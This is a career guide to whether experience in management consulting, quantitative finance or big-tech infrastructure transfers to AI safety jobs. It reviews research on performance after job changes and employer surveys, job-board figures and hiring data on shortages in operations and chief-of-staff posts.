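# Management consulting, finance and big-tech jobs as preparation for AI safety work

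## Which jobs are meant, and where in AI safety do people go from them?

AI safety is the work of reducing serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence. These include deliberate misuse, such as using an AI system to help carry out a cyberattack, and loss of control, where a system pursues goals its developers never intended and they cannot stop it. An AI safety organisation is a nonprofit, company, government body or lab team whose main purpose is to reduce such risks. Some of these teams work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

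Many people who want to do this work start in management consulting, finance or a large technology company. Some plan it that way and treat the first job as training. Others were already years into a career when they began to worry about AI. For both groups the practical question is one of transfer, the extent to which a skill learned in one job raises performance in another. (These employers also hire very selectively, so their alumni may do well later because of whom the firm picked, whatever it taught them.)

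### The three kinds of employer

A strategy consulting firm sells advice to the people who run other organisations. The best known are McKinsey, Bain and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), together called MBB. A partner sells a project, a manager runs it, and analysts and associates do the analysis, according to StrategyU's *The strategy consulting industry in 2026* (2026). Juniors interview the client's staff, build spreadsheets and turn the results into slides. Much of the skill is in problem structuring, which means breaking a vague question into parts that the team can answer separately and rank by importance. For example, a team might split "Why is this retailer losing money?" into questions about prices, rents and unsold stock, and give a junior one of them. *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)*, an older review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who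 want their careers to do good, says that projects last a month or two and that the next may be in a different industry. It also mentions 60-hour weeks and frequent travel.

Partners spend more of their time with client executives, winning the next project and deciding what the team will recommend. *The McKinsey CEO pipeline* (Umoh, 2025) reports that McKinsey has about 3,000 partners. They have no direct bosses, and each builds a personal portfolio of clients. Few juniors become partners. Consultants must make partner, on average within six years, or leave, and most leave within a few years. Neither juniors nor partners run the businesses they advise. Jane Fraser, a former McKinsey partner who now heads Citigroup, gave that as her reason for leaving: "I wanted to actually do, rather than just be accountable for advising."

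A quantitative trading firm, such as Jane Street or Citadel Securities, makes money by buying and selling financial assets, mostly through its own software. A quant is a trader or researcher there who uses statistics and code to find and price trades. A junior trader comes in before the market opens, checks what the firm holds, watches the programs trade, steps in when prices move unusually, and after the close works out why the day made or lost money. A junior researcher sees less of the market and instead takes ideas about what predicts a price, cleans the data, tests the ideas on past years and usually discards them. Senior people decide how much of the firm's money each strategy may risk and when to switch one off, and they are responsible for the profit or loss. In other parts of finance, junior investment bankers build financial models and sales documents for mergers and share offerings,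 while private equity firms buy whole companies, try to make them worth more and sell them some years later.

An infrastructure team at a company such as Google or Amazon builds the systems that other teams' products run on, such as storage, networks and the software that assigns jobs to machines. These are production systems, meaning they serve real users continuously and must stay fast, reliable and secure. A junior engineer changes the code to fix a fault or add a small feature, waits for a colleague to review the change, and releases it to a few machines before the rest. Every few weeks the engineer is on call, and an alert may go off at three in the morning because a data centre is running out of disk space. After a bad outage, the team writes up what failed and what to change. A senior engineer writes less code and spends the week writing design documents, reviewing other people's designs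 and working on slow changes that involve many teams, such as replacing, without downtime, a database that half the company uses.

### The jobs at the other end

The closest match for consultants is operations and leadership work at a nonprofit. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes the typical posts. A chief operating officer (COO) helps set the strategy and builds the systems that carry it out. A chief of staff helps a leader get more done by taking over projects, preparing decisions and following them through. Recruiting leads find and assess candidates, and programme managers design and run programmes such as fellowships and workshops.

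Research covers experiments on existing models (such as testing whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test), attempts to understand a model's internal workings, and theory. Someone with strong coding skills and no research record may start as a research engineer, who builds and runs the experiments. Research managers plan projects, set goals and review papers. They need some knowledge of the research they oversee, though less than the researchers have.

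Safety engineering means building and running the software that tests, monitors, secures or restricts AI systems. A safety engineer at a frontier lab might work on a program that blocks an AI agent's dangerous commands, or on the isolated computers where the lab tests new models. It is the destination most like infrastructure work. *A plea to the laid off from an ex-Googler*, which urges people looking for work to consider AI safety, lists safety engineer, research engineer and founder among the options for technical readers.

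Policy organisations include think tanks such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, advocacy groups, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Their staff write briefings, comment on draft laws and explain technical findings to officials. Grantmakers work for foundations and decide which AI safety projects to fund. They read proposals, question applicants, consult experts and recommend how much to give.

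### What changes with size

Outside the labs and governments, most of these employers are small. 80,000 Hours' 2019 article *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths* described most of the organisations it recommended, in AI and other fields, as nonprofits with under 50 employees or academic institutes. Some have grown since. In its newer review of scaling jobs, 80,000 Hours mentions an AI safety nonprofit that plans to expand from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

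A 40-person nonprofit asks one person to do work that a firm of thousands gives to a department. Umoh reports that when McKinsey reviews a single partner, a committee conducts 20 to 30 interviews, which at the nonprofit would involve half the staff or more. The nonprofit's COO will probably hand payroll and tax to someone else but may personally run a hiring round or an event, and senior hires sometimes end up with administrative chores. Small organisations often don't have systems in place yet. 80,000 Hours described this as a drawback of consulting as training for operations, because analysts at the top firms learn to optimise the systems of large organisations, while the employers it had in mind mostly needed someone to set up and run key systems at small ones.

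### Context, mission alignment and generalist roles

Small teams also have little time to teach newcomers, which is one reason their job advertisements and rejection letters rely on a few terms that outsiders find hard to understand.

Context is working knowledge of AI risk, the field's organisations and the reasons for their priorities. For example, a finance director at an ordinary charity might build up reserves and sign a ten-year lease, but a team that expects AI to transform the world within a few years may want to spend most of its money before then. A finance director with context would understand why without being told. The amount of context needed varies by organisation and role. 80,000 Hours contrasts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose detailed worldview affects all of its work, with CSET, which has less of a house view. A well-defined job, such as building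 an IT system, typically needs less context.

Mission alignment means caring about the organisation's purpose, and is separate from the technical problem of aligning AI systems with what people want. A banker who would halve their salary to work on AI risk has mission alignment, but lacks context if they can't tell an organisation that tests models from one that lobbies legislators. Someone can also have context without mission alignment, such as a journalist who has covered the labs for years and thinks the danger is overblown.

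A generalist role is a non-research role such as operations, programme management, recruiting or chief of staff. Despite the name, the work is often specialised. One example, listed on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* with a September 2026 deadline, is "Executive Business Partner" at the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation over AI risk. The advertised salary was £89,710 to £110,531 in London, or $128,008 to $157,718 in San Francisco.

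### Why people recommended the prestigious employers

The case for starting at a firm like McKinsey or Google was that it trains its staff well, impresses later employers, pays enough to allow some saving, and keeps most career options open. 80,000 Hours made this case in its early career guide but later changed its mind. Its 2017 annual review listed promoting prestigious corporate jobs too much as a likely mistake. By 2019, it thought that someone with an offer from a top consulting firm had at least a 65% chance of finding a better option through a wider search. New consultants had often saved less than hoped because they spent like the people around them. Among the people 80,000 Hours had advised over seven years, those who took corporate jobs and came back did not seem to have more useful skills or more senior positions than those who had worked on the problems directly throughout. That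 comparison rests on the advisers' impressions of their own clients, and they said it was equally unclear whether the corporate group had ended up worse off.

Advice to graduates is still unenthusiastic about these jobs. The current 80,000 Hours guide, *Which jobs best advance your career?*, lists six kinds of job that it argues can often beat the "brand name" default. But the newer review of scaling jobs names consulting, finance and tech among the backgrounds that could make someone a great fit, provided they also have deep knowledge of AI safety. The two views are compatible because the guide is about what a 22-year-old should choose, while the review is about experience a 35-year-old already has.

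### How many make the move

There are at least figures on where consultants go in general. They come from Management Consulted, a company that prepares applicants for consulting interviews and collects job changes from LinkedIn. *Consulting Exit Ramps* (Schmitt, 2025) covers people who had just left one of the three big firms. *The Consulting Conveyor Belt* (Ethier, 2026) covers a larger group that also includes alumni making their second or later move.

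| | Schmitt: leavers, August to November 2025 | Ethier: all job changes, January to March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 1,644 | 2,393 |
| Software development | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| Financial services | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| Venture capital and private equity | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Vice president or director | 21.1% | 47.6% |
| Founder | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| Chief of staff | no separate figure | 2.1% |

About one in four moves in 2026 was to tech, counting software and other technology companies together. The summary box in Management Consulted's *MBB Exit Opportunities* (2026) still lists consulting and advisory work as the largest category, but the report's industry figures contradict this. Ethier takes the share of vice presidents and directors as a sign that companies have grown comfortable putting former consultants in charge. Much of the jump in that share could come from the change of sample,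 since people on their third job after McKinsey are older. The largest group of recent leavers, 31.1%, became consultants again or individual contributors, and that figure is the better guide for someone about to resign.

The chief-of-staff share comes to about 50 people, and Management Consulted puts COOs at 1.7%, or about 40. So few consultants move into either role in any industry, though these are two of the posts that AI safety nonprofits offer to people with this background. The counts leave out anyone who has not updated their LinkedIn profile and anyone at a start-up that has not yet been publicly announced.

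Nobody appears to have counted how many consultants, traders or engineers move into AI safety. The consulting figures don't list it separately, and the charts group most categories below 1% under "other". One per cent of the 2026 sample is 24 people, so even a flow too small to appear in the charts could matter a good deal to employers with 40 staff. Consultants for Impact, a nonprofit that helps consultants find work with more social value, supports more than 1,500 of them according to Idealist's *Consultants for Impact* page, but that number covers every cause and is little guide to how many have changed jobs. In a July 2026 Business Insider story on consultants going into AI safety and governance, Management Consulted's chief operating officer, Namaan Mian, offered no figure. Management Consulted's *Consultants have found an unlikely new career path* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Anecdotally,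 the field is gaining popularity."

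## How much of a person's performance survives a change of employer?

Some employers produce far more than their share of leaders. According to O'Reilly's *Leaderocity*, a book by a former General Electric (GE) executive, 36 companies known as "CEO factories" supplied 20.5% of the chief executives appointed by American companies in the S&P 1500 index between 1992 and 2010. GE supplied the most, and McKinsey is another example.

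A figure like that has three possible explanations. The job may have taught people skills they could use elsewhere. The employer may have picked people who would have done well anyway (a selection effect). Or the name on the CV may have helped alumni get better jobs than equally able people from less famous places. The difference matters a lot to a graduate choosing a first job, because only the training would make them better at AI safety work. It matters less to an employer reading CVs. If McKinsey's interviews are good at finding able people, the name is useful information even if the job taught them nothing.

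The explanations also reinforce each other, because a firm that trains well will soon have better recruits too. Western News reports, in an article on a study of GE's management development, that managers who did well after leaving gave GE a reputation for producing chief executives, which helped it attract the best people.

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of training would be to have a firm with more qualified applicants than places choose among them by lottery, then compare the winners with the losers ten years later. Without a lottery, one could compare people who took an offer with people who turned it down, although the second group may have had something better to go to. The effect of training should also grow with time at the firm and appear in the tasks the firm practises. Three years of client interviews, for example, should improve someone's interviewing but not their coding.

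A former employer's name should matter most before anyone has seen the person work. A hiring organization could check this by giving applicants a work test, a sample of the job's tasks, marked by people who don't know where each applicant has worked. If a firm's alumni get more interviews than other applicants but score no higher on the test, they probably owe the interviews to the firm's name.

Most research on the subject does something easier. It follows people with a measurable record and looks at what happens when they move.

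### The same skills in different proportions

Economists usually divide skills into general ones, which are useful everywhere, and firm-specific ones, whose value depends on one employer's tools, colleagues or procedures. In *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, Lazear (2003) considered the standard examples of firm-specific skills weak, including "knowing how to find the restrooms". Yet in many studies, pay seemed to depend almost as much on years with one employer as on total years of work.

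Lazear (2009) proposed that all of a worker's skills could be general, as long as firms use them in different proportions. His example was a small Silicon Valley start-up that sold tax software and needed managers who knew some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Many firms need each of these skills, but hardly any other firm needs all three in the same proportions, so a manager who leaves will probably have to let one go unused.

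With two skills, A and B, a worker's value at firm *i* is

value = λᵢA + (1 − λᵢ)B

where λᵢ is the weight that the firm puts on skill A, somewhere between 0 and 1. Moving from firm 1 to firm 2 then costs the worker (λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B). The loss is large when the two firms want different things and the worker is much better at what the old firm wanted. Someone equally good at both skills loses nothing wherever they go.

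An invented example with four skills shows how this could work for a consultant who becomes chief of staff at an AI safety nonprofit. Scores are out of 10, and "context" again means knowledge of AI risk and the field.

| Skill | Consultant's score | Weight in consulting | Weight as chief of staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis | 9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Communication | 8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Managing people | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
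| Context | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Weighted total** | | **8.1** | **5.4** |

The consultant is just as able after the move, but their total score drops from 8.1 to 5.4. Raising their context score from 1 to 6 would bring the total up to 6.9. Their analysis score is already 9, so raising it to a perfect 10 would add only 0.3.

Suppose a programme manager already in the field scores 6 on analysis, 6 on communication, 5 on managing people and 8 on context. At the consulting firm this person would be worth 5.9, far less than the consultant. As chief of staff they'd be worth 6.4, so the nonprofit should prefer them to a consultant who has just arrived. But the consultant would overtake them once the consultant's context score rose to a little over 4.

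The numbers are invented, and a weighted sum lets a strength in one area make up for any gap in another. A chief of staff with almost no context might prepare the wrong decisions very well, and should then score much lower than 5.4.

Lazear also let workers choose what to learn. People who expect to stay learn what their own firm rewards, and lose a lot if the job ends. People who expect to leave learn what the average outside employer rewards, and may even gain by moving. In one set of simulations, where each firm used only one of the two skills, stayers out-earned leavers by 0.445 when the chance of staying was 90%, and by 0.148 when it was 30%. (The gain from experience that both groups shared was about 0.5.)

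Most consultants leave within a few years and know this when they join, so the model predicts that they will learn skills other employers will pay for. But those employers are mostly software and financial companies, which have little reason to pay for knowledge of AI risk.

### Star analysts

Security analysts research companies' shares for the clients of investment banks. The job is much the same at every bank, and in IESE Insight, Harvard Business School professor Boris Groysberg describes the belief that a star at Goldman Sachs could move to Morgan Stanley "without missing a beat".

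*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that, overall, stars who switched employers performed worse immediately, and that the decline lasted at least five years. It was steepest for those who moved to a weaker firm or moved alone. Those who moved between equally capable firms recovered after two years, and those who joined a better firm or brought teammates showed no significant decline. A companion article, *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), found that the group a star joined also performed worse afterwards. It drew on 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

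CBS News' *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, a summary of that article, puts the fall in performance at up to 20% and attributes 70% of a star's performance to the employer's resources and qualities. Both numbers can be right only if the new employer replaces most of what the old one provided. A bank can do that for an analyst, but a nonprofit with no data team or research library would find it harder.

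Analysts earn the title of "star" in an annual election run by *Institutional Investor* magazine, and those who win partly by luck will tend to do worse the next year whether or not they change employers. *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?* (2014) tests skill against luck, among other hypotheses. Luck can't easily explain the whole pattern, because analysts who move with their teams should then do worse too.

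Lost publicity is harder to dismiss as a reason that performance drops after a move. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make 'Star' Hires Pay Off* reports that analysts did better with more high-quality colleagues, and that good salespeople helped by making sure clients knew the analyst's name. An analyst who changes employers may therefore write equally good research that clients no longer notice.

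The type of role matters too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Stars Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* describes retail brokers as more portable than salespeople who serve large institutions, because the salespeople are more likely to work in teams. According to American Banker's *How Women Succeed on Wall Street*, star women tended to stay successful with or without their teams. Groysberg suspected that they may have been more talented to begin with because they had to work harder to become stars, which would be a selection effect.

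### Surgeons at more than one hospital

Analysts choose when to leave, so something else may be going wrong in their careers at the same time. Studying heart surgeons gets around this problem. *The Surgeon Shuffle* (Hiller, 2024) explains that they often operate at several hospitals in the same year, which lets researchers separate the surgeon's contribution from the hospital's.

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, tested whether surgeons' practice at one hospital reduced patient deaths when they operated at another. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations they had recently done there. Operations at other hospitals made no significant difference.

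Talent and reputation can't easily explain this, since the same surgeon operates at both hospitals. The finding also goes against Lazear's view that knowledge useful at only one employer is too minor to matter much. A bypass operation requires the same skills everywhere, but the surgeon still has to know each hospital's equipment and team. However, surgeons don't choose their hospitals at random, and "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a small one.

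Research on people who return to an old employer supports the same conclusion. *In with the old* (2021) compared 2,053 returning employees with 10,858 new hires over eight years at a large health care organisation. The returning employees performed better in their first job after coming back, and the gap was wider in jobs that needed more coordination with colleagues. Selection must explain part of the gap, because an employer knows which former staff it wants back.

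### Chief executives from General Electric

Groysberg, McLean and Nohria followed 20 GE executives who left to run other companies. Hansen (2008) reports in *Training the Top at GE* that 17 of the 20 appointments immediately raised the new company's share price, and that the average gain across the group was $1.1 billion.

Later results depended on whether the manager's experience fit the new company's needs. The researchers judged this by using each manager's career to class them as a cost cutter, a grower or someone used to cyclical industries. Adam Smith, Esq. (2006), a site about law-firm management, reports that shares beat their expected return by 14.1% a year in the nine cases that matched and fell short by 39.8% a year in the eleven that didn't. For example, John Trani had led GE's plastics business through a long period of growth and then took over Stanley Works, a toolmaker with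 flat sales that needed to control costs. Three years later its shares were trailing by 10% a year.

The arrival of 17 of the 20 executives raised the share price, so at least eight of the eleven mismatched ones were among them. Investors apparently valued the GE name, or assumed the executives' talent would carry over to any company. But the groups are so small that one or two disasters could account for much of the gap between them, and a company's share price depends on many things besides its chief executive.

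*Experience Matters?* (Hamori and Koyuncu, 2015) suggests that a close match between jobs is not always best. Among the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies of 2005, those who had already been chief executive elsewhere were associated with worse financial performance. The result was worst for people who came straight from the previous post, or whose earlier company was similar in size or industry. Hamori and Koyuncu argue that successful people repeat what worked last time and are slow to notice that the situation has changed. Struggling companies might also be more likely to hire an experienced chief executive, although the analysis controlled for the company's earlier performance.

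### The distance between two occupations

The largest body of evidence concerns ordinary workers. In *How General is Human Capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2008) combined the job histories of more than 100,000 people in Germany from 1975 to 2001 with surveys in which 30,000 employees described their tasks. They used this data to measure how much the tasks in two occupations differ. Bakers and cooks do similar work, while the biggest change in the data is from banker to unskilled construction worker.

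In the simplest version of the model, tasks are either analytical or manual. If analytical tasks make up 75% of the old job and 50% of the new one, the distance between the jobs is 0.25, and the worker keeps 75% of the task-specific skill they had built up. Consistent with this, people mostly moved to occupations with similar tasks, and more so as they gained experience. Workers who lost their jobs and found work in a similar occupation took a 12% pay cut, while those who had to move to a very different one lost almost three times as much.

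The draft attributes at least 40% of university graduates' wage growth over ten years to task-specific skill. The published version, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), puts the contribution at up to 52% of overall wage growth. This is fairly good evidence that jobs teach people something and that much of it survives a move to similar work. However, wages are only a rough measure of performance, and people who find a similar job quickly may be the better workers.

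### Moving to a small, mission-driven organisation

Lazear's model predicts larger losses when there are few suitable employers, when the old firm used an unusual mix of skills, and when someone leaves a large firm. It predicts smaller losses for people who join a large firm, since it has more roles that might suit them. By most of these criteria, someone who leaves Google for a 40-person nonprofit would lose more. They would also resemble the analysts who did worst, those who moved alone to a firm with fewer resources. But the nonprofit may have much better colleagues for the work, such as people who have studied AI risk for ten years, in which case it isn't clear which employer is weaker.

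The research on occupations suggests comparing tasks before job titles. An engineer who ran isolated servers at a technology company and now runs them for a lab's safety team should keep more of their skill than one who becomes head of operations. The GE study suggests that the organisation's stage also matters. A nonprofit that plans to double its staff within a year needs someone who has built teams, and a consultant who spent five years cutting costs may be the wrong choice, however good they were at it. The study of surgeons is a reason to expect a slow start even when the tasks and the organisation's stage both match the person's experience.

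These findings apply only loosely to AI safety, because none of the researchers studied it. Most of them looked at people who did the same job for a new employer. A consultant who becomes a chief of staff changes both job and employer, which probably makes the loss in performance larger. The people who moved were also not a random sample. An analyst may leave because work is already going badly, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. Someone who takes a pay cut to work on AI risk has often spent months reading about it first, and will probably do better than a randomly chosen colleague would.

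These studies also mostly compare a person's performance before and after a move, whereas a nonprofit has to compare applicants with each other. A consultant who performs a third worse after the move may still be the best applicant.

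## What do AI safety employers say they are short of?

AI safety organisations say their hardest posts to fill are mostly senior ones in operations and management, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and director of operations. They often leave jobs empty for months, and may prefer that to hiring the best applicant. These vacancies are less encouraging for a consultant or a manager at a technology company than they may seem, because the same organisations can get hundreds of applications for a single post.

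### What leaders and funders report

For *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations whom they expected to hire in the coming years, how people could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find in applicants. They had particular trouble finding people who could be great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens with AI context. A few years at McKinsey might help someone become a good chief of staff.

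These results appeared in a newsletter for job seekers that gave no counts, so "hard to find" could reflect five answers or thirty. The newsletter also doesn't explain how 80,000 Hours chose the 38 leaders or how many others it approached.

The leaders were fairly relaxed about preparation. Several thought that, except in technical research, a talented person or someone with one to three years of relevant experience could get enough context on AI safety from a fellowship or a BlueDot Impact course. One to three years of general policy experience also seemed enough for policy jobs.

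In its later review of scaling jobs, 80,000 Hours puts much more emphasis on management. It reports that two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, both found that organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, including COOs, chiefs of staff, and experienced managers of programmes and people. If its own survey is the one of 38 leaders, the newsletter left most of this out, since chief of staff is the only one of these posts it mentions. That's possible, because the newsletter picked out suggestions for job hunters and didn't try to report every answer.

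The grantmaker appears never to have published its survey, and 80,000 Hours doesn't name the grantmaker or give the survey's date, sample or questions. If the grantmaker asked many of the same 38 people, its survey adds little independent evidence. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, is an obvious candidate. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes surveys it ran in 2020 and 2023, but those asked a few hundred people what had influenced their careers, not what employers were short of.

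Coefficient Giving, though, has described its own needs in a job advertisement, *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*. It calls leadership capacity "an increasingly important constraint" on a division that expected to give away more than $500 million in 2025, and says that hiring senior generalists, for example as chief of staff, had helped. An advertisement has to make the job sound important, but this one at least refers to people the employer has already hired.

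### What the job advertisements ask for

A leader who answers a survey may be thinking of one difficult hire, so job advertisements give a broader picture of what employers want when they have a vacancy and the money to fill it. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. Each posting has one or more tags for the main skills it needs, and the table shows how common some of the tags are.

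| Skill tag | All postings (3,654) | Leadership posts (349) | AI labs (645) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 43.0% | 8.6% | 37.1% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 33.8% | 14.0% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 2.9% | 39.2% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 35.5% | 6.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 6.0% | 48.7% |
| Management | 14.0% | 52.4% | no figure |
| Strategy | 12.2% | 27.2% | 8.4% |

Leadership posts here are those with a word like "chief", "head", "director" or "founder" in the title. The labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The operations figures are somewhat too high, because the board had no separate tag for strategy until mid-2024 and put those jobs under operations. (The 12.2% for strategy covers only postings since then.)

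Management and operations are the most common pair of skills in leadership posts, appearing together in 73 of the 349. Management and strategy appear together in 57, and management and policy in 54. These pairs are common mainly because each skill is common in leadership posts. Management is tagged in 183 posts and operations in 124, so if the tags were distributed independently, about 65 posts would have both. Management and policy would appear together in about 62, more than the actual 54. So the tags don't suggest that employers particularly want any of these pairs of skills together.

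Of the 645 job postings at the labs, 20% combine information security with software engineering, 17% combine research with software engineering, and only 42 (about 7%) have the operations tag. An engineer and a consultant could therefore form quite different ideas of what the field needs from the same job board.

Counts of job listings don't measure a shortage directly. A job filled in a week counts the same as one left open for a year, and a job advertised twice may count double. 80,000 Hours also chooses which jobs to list, and organisations fill many senior posts without advertising them.

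*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) takes its vacancies directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations rather than from the job board. On 17 June 2026 they had 69 open roles, of which 46% had an explicitly senior title and 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers. However, a count on a single day overrepresents jobs that take a long time to fill. If an organisation hires one senior and one junior person a year, and the senior search takes six months while the junior one takes a month, the senior job is six times as likely to be open on a random day.

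### How much of the evidence is independent?

The widest survey of the evidence is *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), which covers the posts and documents on hiring in the field from roughly the previous three years. Zurek also interviewed five senior operations professionals. Zurek agrees that senior operators are scarce, and writes that employers need someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but "the market mostly offers well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors".

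Other parts of the field have different shortages. Technical research fellowships expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, but there are too few senior researchers to supervise them. MATS, a research fellowship, heard about the same shortage of supervisors in 23 interviews in late 2025. AI security has very few training programmes, although almost half of lab job postings require the skill. Grantmaking employs only 30 to 60 people worldwide. Zurek found almost no public information about whom policy organisations need.

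Zurek also found no solid data on whether the field lacks leaders and founders, but suspects that it does and points out that a shortage of leaders would be hard to see from outside. When a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of duty, leaving no vacancy to count.

Organisations can generally hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but find this harder with programme managers and recruiters, who need context about the field to do the job well. The posts where employers complain most of a shortage are often those for which outside experience, such as time at a bank or consulting firm, is least sufficient.

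Zurek acknowledges that this literature depends on few people. The part on grantmaking relies heavily on posts by Coefficient Giving staff, and the rest on MATS and one of its leaders, Ryan Kidd. Zurek had been in the field for four months at the time. The review and the count of job-board tags have the same author, so they aren't independent checks on the surveys.

Repetition can make a claim like this look better supported than it is. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a page for an online event, says that "two recent analyses converge on the same diagnosis", which is that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants and other jobs only a few. But people who write such analyses read each other's work and often talk to the same employers. Many also run courses, fellowships or advice services for the people who are supposedly missing. They may well be right, and they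 learned about the problem by running those services, but it would be useful to hear more from employers who have no programme to fill.

### How can hundreds apply and nobody get hired?

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a review of jobs that bring people into the field and support them, says that some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants. Those few tend to get several offers. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run the fellowship.

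Other employers report less difficulty hiring. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on interviews in 2026, mentions a job that drew 670 applications and a hiring manager who routinely saw at least 20 apparently qualified people per round. In an earlier set of interviews, the leader of a small research organisation said that its latest difficulty in operations was over because a contact had recommended someone. So the shortage doesn't affect every employer, and it may barely affect those with good contacts.

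These accounts are compatible if the scarce thing is a combination of traits. Suppose 500 people apply to be chief of staff at an AI safety nonprofit. Of these, 20% have the right experience, 10% have context and 30% have mission alignment. If having one trait makes a person no more or less likely to have another, the number with all three is

500 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3

The percentages are invented, but they show how quickly a large pool shrinks.

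| What the employer insists on | Suitable applicants |
| --- | --- |
| Experience | 100 |
| Experience and mission alignment | 30 |
| Experience and context | 10 |
| Experience, context and mission alignment | 3 |

If the nonprofit advertised more widely and drew 1,000 similar applicants, it would have six suitable ones, but it would have to turn down nearly 500 more people. Doubling the share of applicants who have context would also give it six suitable applicants, with no extra CVs to read.

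The three suitable people are probably applying elsewhere too. If ten organisations each attract the same 500 applicants, at least seven will not find a chief of staff. Each of those seven can truthfully say that it had 500 applicants and hired nobody. Anyone who adds up the applications will get 5,000 and may blame the employers for the vacancies.

In reality, the traits aren't independent. People who care about AI risk are more likely to have read about it, so context and mission alignment often go together. If all 50 applicants with context also had mission alignment, and a fifth of them had the right experience, ten would be suitable. But many people with context got it recently, through student groups and fellowships, and haven't had time to become experienced managers. If only one in 25 of those 50 had the right experience, only two would be suitable.

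The result depends even more on whether the new hire needs context before starting. If the nonprofit could teach it in the first few weeks, it could choose among 30 people. Some employers seem to think this is realistic, since several of the 38 leaders said a course or fellowship could be enough. But the hiring managers whom 80,000 Hours consulted for its review of scaling jobs often want senior staff to know the field already. They say much of this knowledge isn't written down and takes time to absorb. Both groups could be right about different jobs. A course may prepare someone to run a workshop, but a chief of staff may have to decide in the director's absence which donors to approach or how much risk to take with the organisation's reputation.

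### Whom do they hire in the end?

Whom employers hire shows what they will give up when they can't have everything, but there is less evidence on this than on what they say they want. By mid-July 2026, only seven of 27 searches for senior operations staff in AI safety had ended in a hire in the previous six months. Many had been running for at least four months, some with high hundreds of applicants. A few more ended in a hire the following month. This tally is rough, but it fits the surveys better than the idea that employers have no real difficulty hiring.

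When employers compromise, they often seem to accept less experience. 80,000 Hours reports that many AI safety organisations have trained and promoted junior staff into senior roles instead of hiring from outside. One expert would trade several years of management experience for someone who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy, such as by drawing up a budget on the assumption that transformative AI is close. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has said that great junior operations staff can often "eat their boss's job".

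Coefficient Giving has also hired grantmakers early in their careers. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of its staff wrote that people straight out of university are often suitable for general grantmaking jobs. The comment named four such hires and said that all of them had directed a lot of money and contributed to the team's strategy within 18 months. Some jobs need years of experience, such as those for specialists in information security or China. A shortage of experienced managers also eventually limits how many juniors the team can hire.

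Employers may hire a committed 24-year-old instead of a manager who doesn't know the field because they have learned that the 24-year-old is worth more to them, or because the manager won't take the job. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, which grew out of interviews with senior people who work on AI assurance, supports the second explanation. It argues that large foundations attract senior people by offering several years of job security, real power to make decisions and pay that competes with industry, while the organisations they fund regularly struggle to offer any of these. If so, these organisations are short of senior people partly because of the terms they offer.

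The organisations behind the 27 searches mostly said they weren't finding applicants with enough context, mission alignment or experience. That counts somewhat against the argument about pay and security, though employers don't hear from people who saw the salary and decided not to apply. Figures on how many finalists turn down offers would help to distinguish between the two explanations, but nobody appears to have published any.

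### Do they ask for consultants, financiers or engineers?

Very little of this evidence mentions consulting firms, banks or large technology companies. The newsletter mentions none of the three. The 38 leaders recommended start-ups several times as a place to gain operations or engineering experience and get used to moving fast. 80,000 Hours' fieldbuilding review recommends backgrounds in people management, project management and entrepreneurship, but doesn't specify where to acquire them. Zurek refers more generally to experience from outside the field, and mentions Consultants for Impact only as one of several groups that try to bring in people who have it.

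The job board's tags describe skills rather than former employers. The tags closest to big-tech work are software engineering and information security, and employers ask for both in large numbers. Consulting has no tag, and the nearest matches are strategy and management. Finance has one, but it appears on only 43 postings, 27 of which also ask for operations skills. Those are probably jobs managing an organisation's budget and accounts, which would suit a financial controller much better than a quant.

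The clearest endorsement is in 80,000 Hours' review of scaling jobs, whose summary names consulting, finance and tech. The review's more detailed list of useful experience leaves out finance and puts experience at a fast-growing start-up or nonprofit first. The review says a top candidate might have led operations while the staff grew from a handful to 30, or from 30 to 100. The list also includes senior roles in strategy consulting and technology companies, especially for people who have worked in small teams or run their own programmes inside a large firm.

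## What can management consultants do in operations, strategy and chief-of-staff roles?

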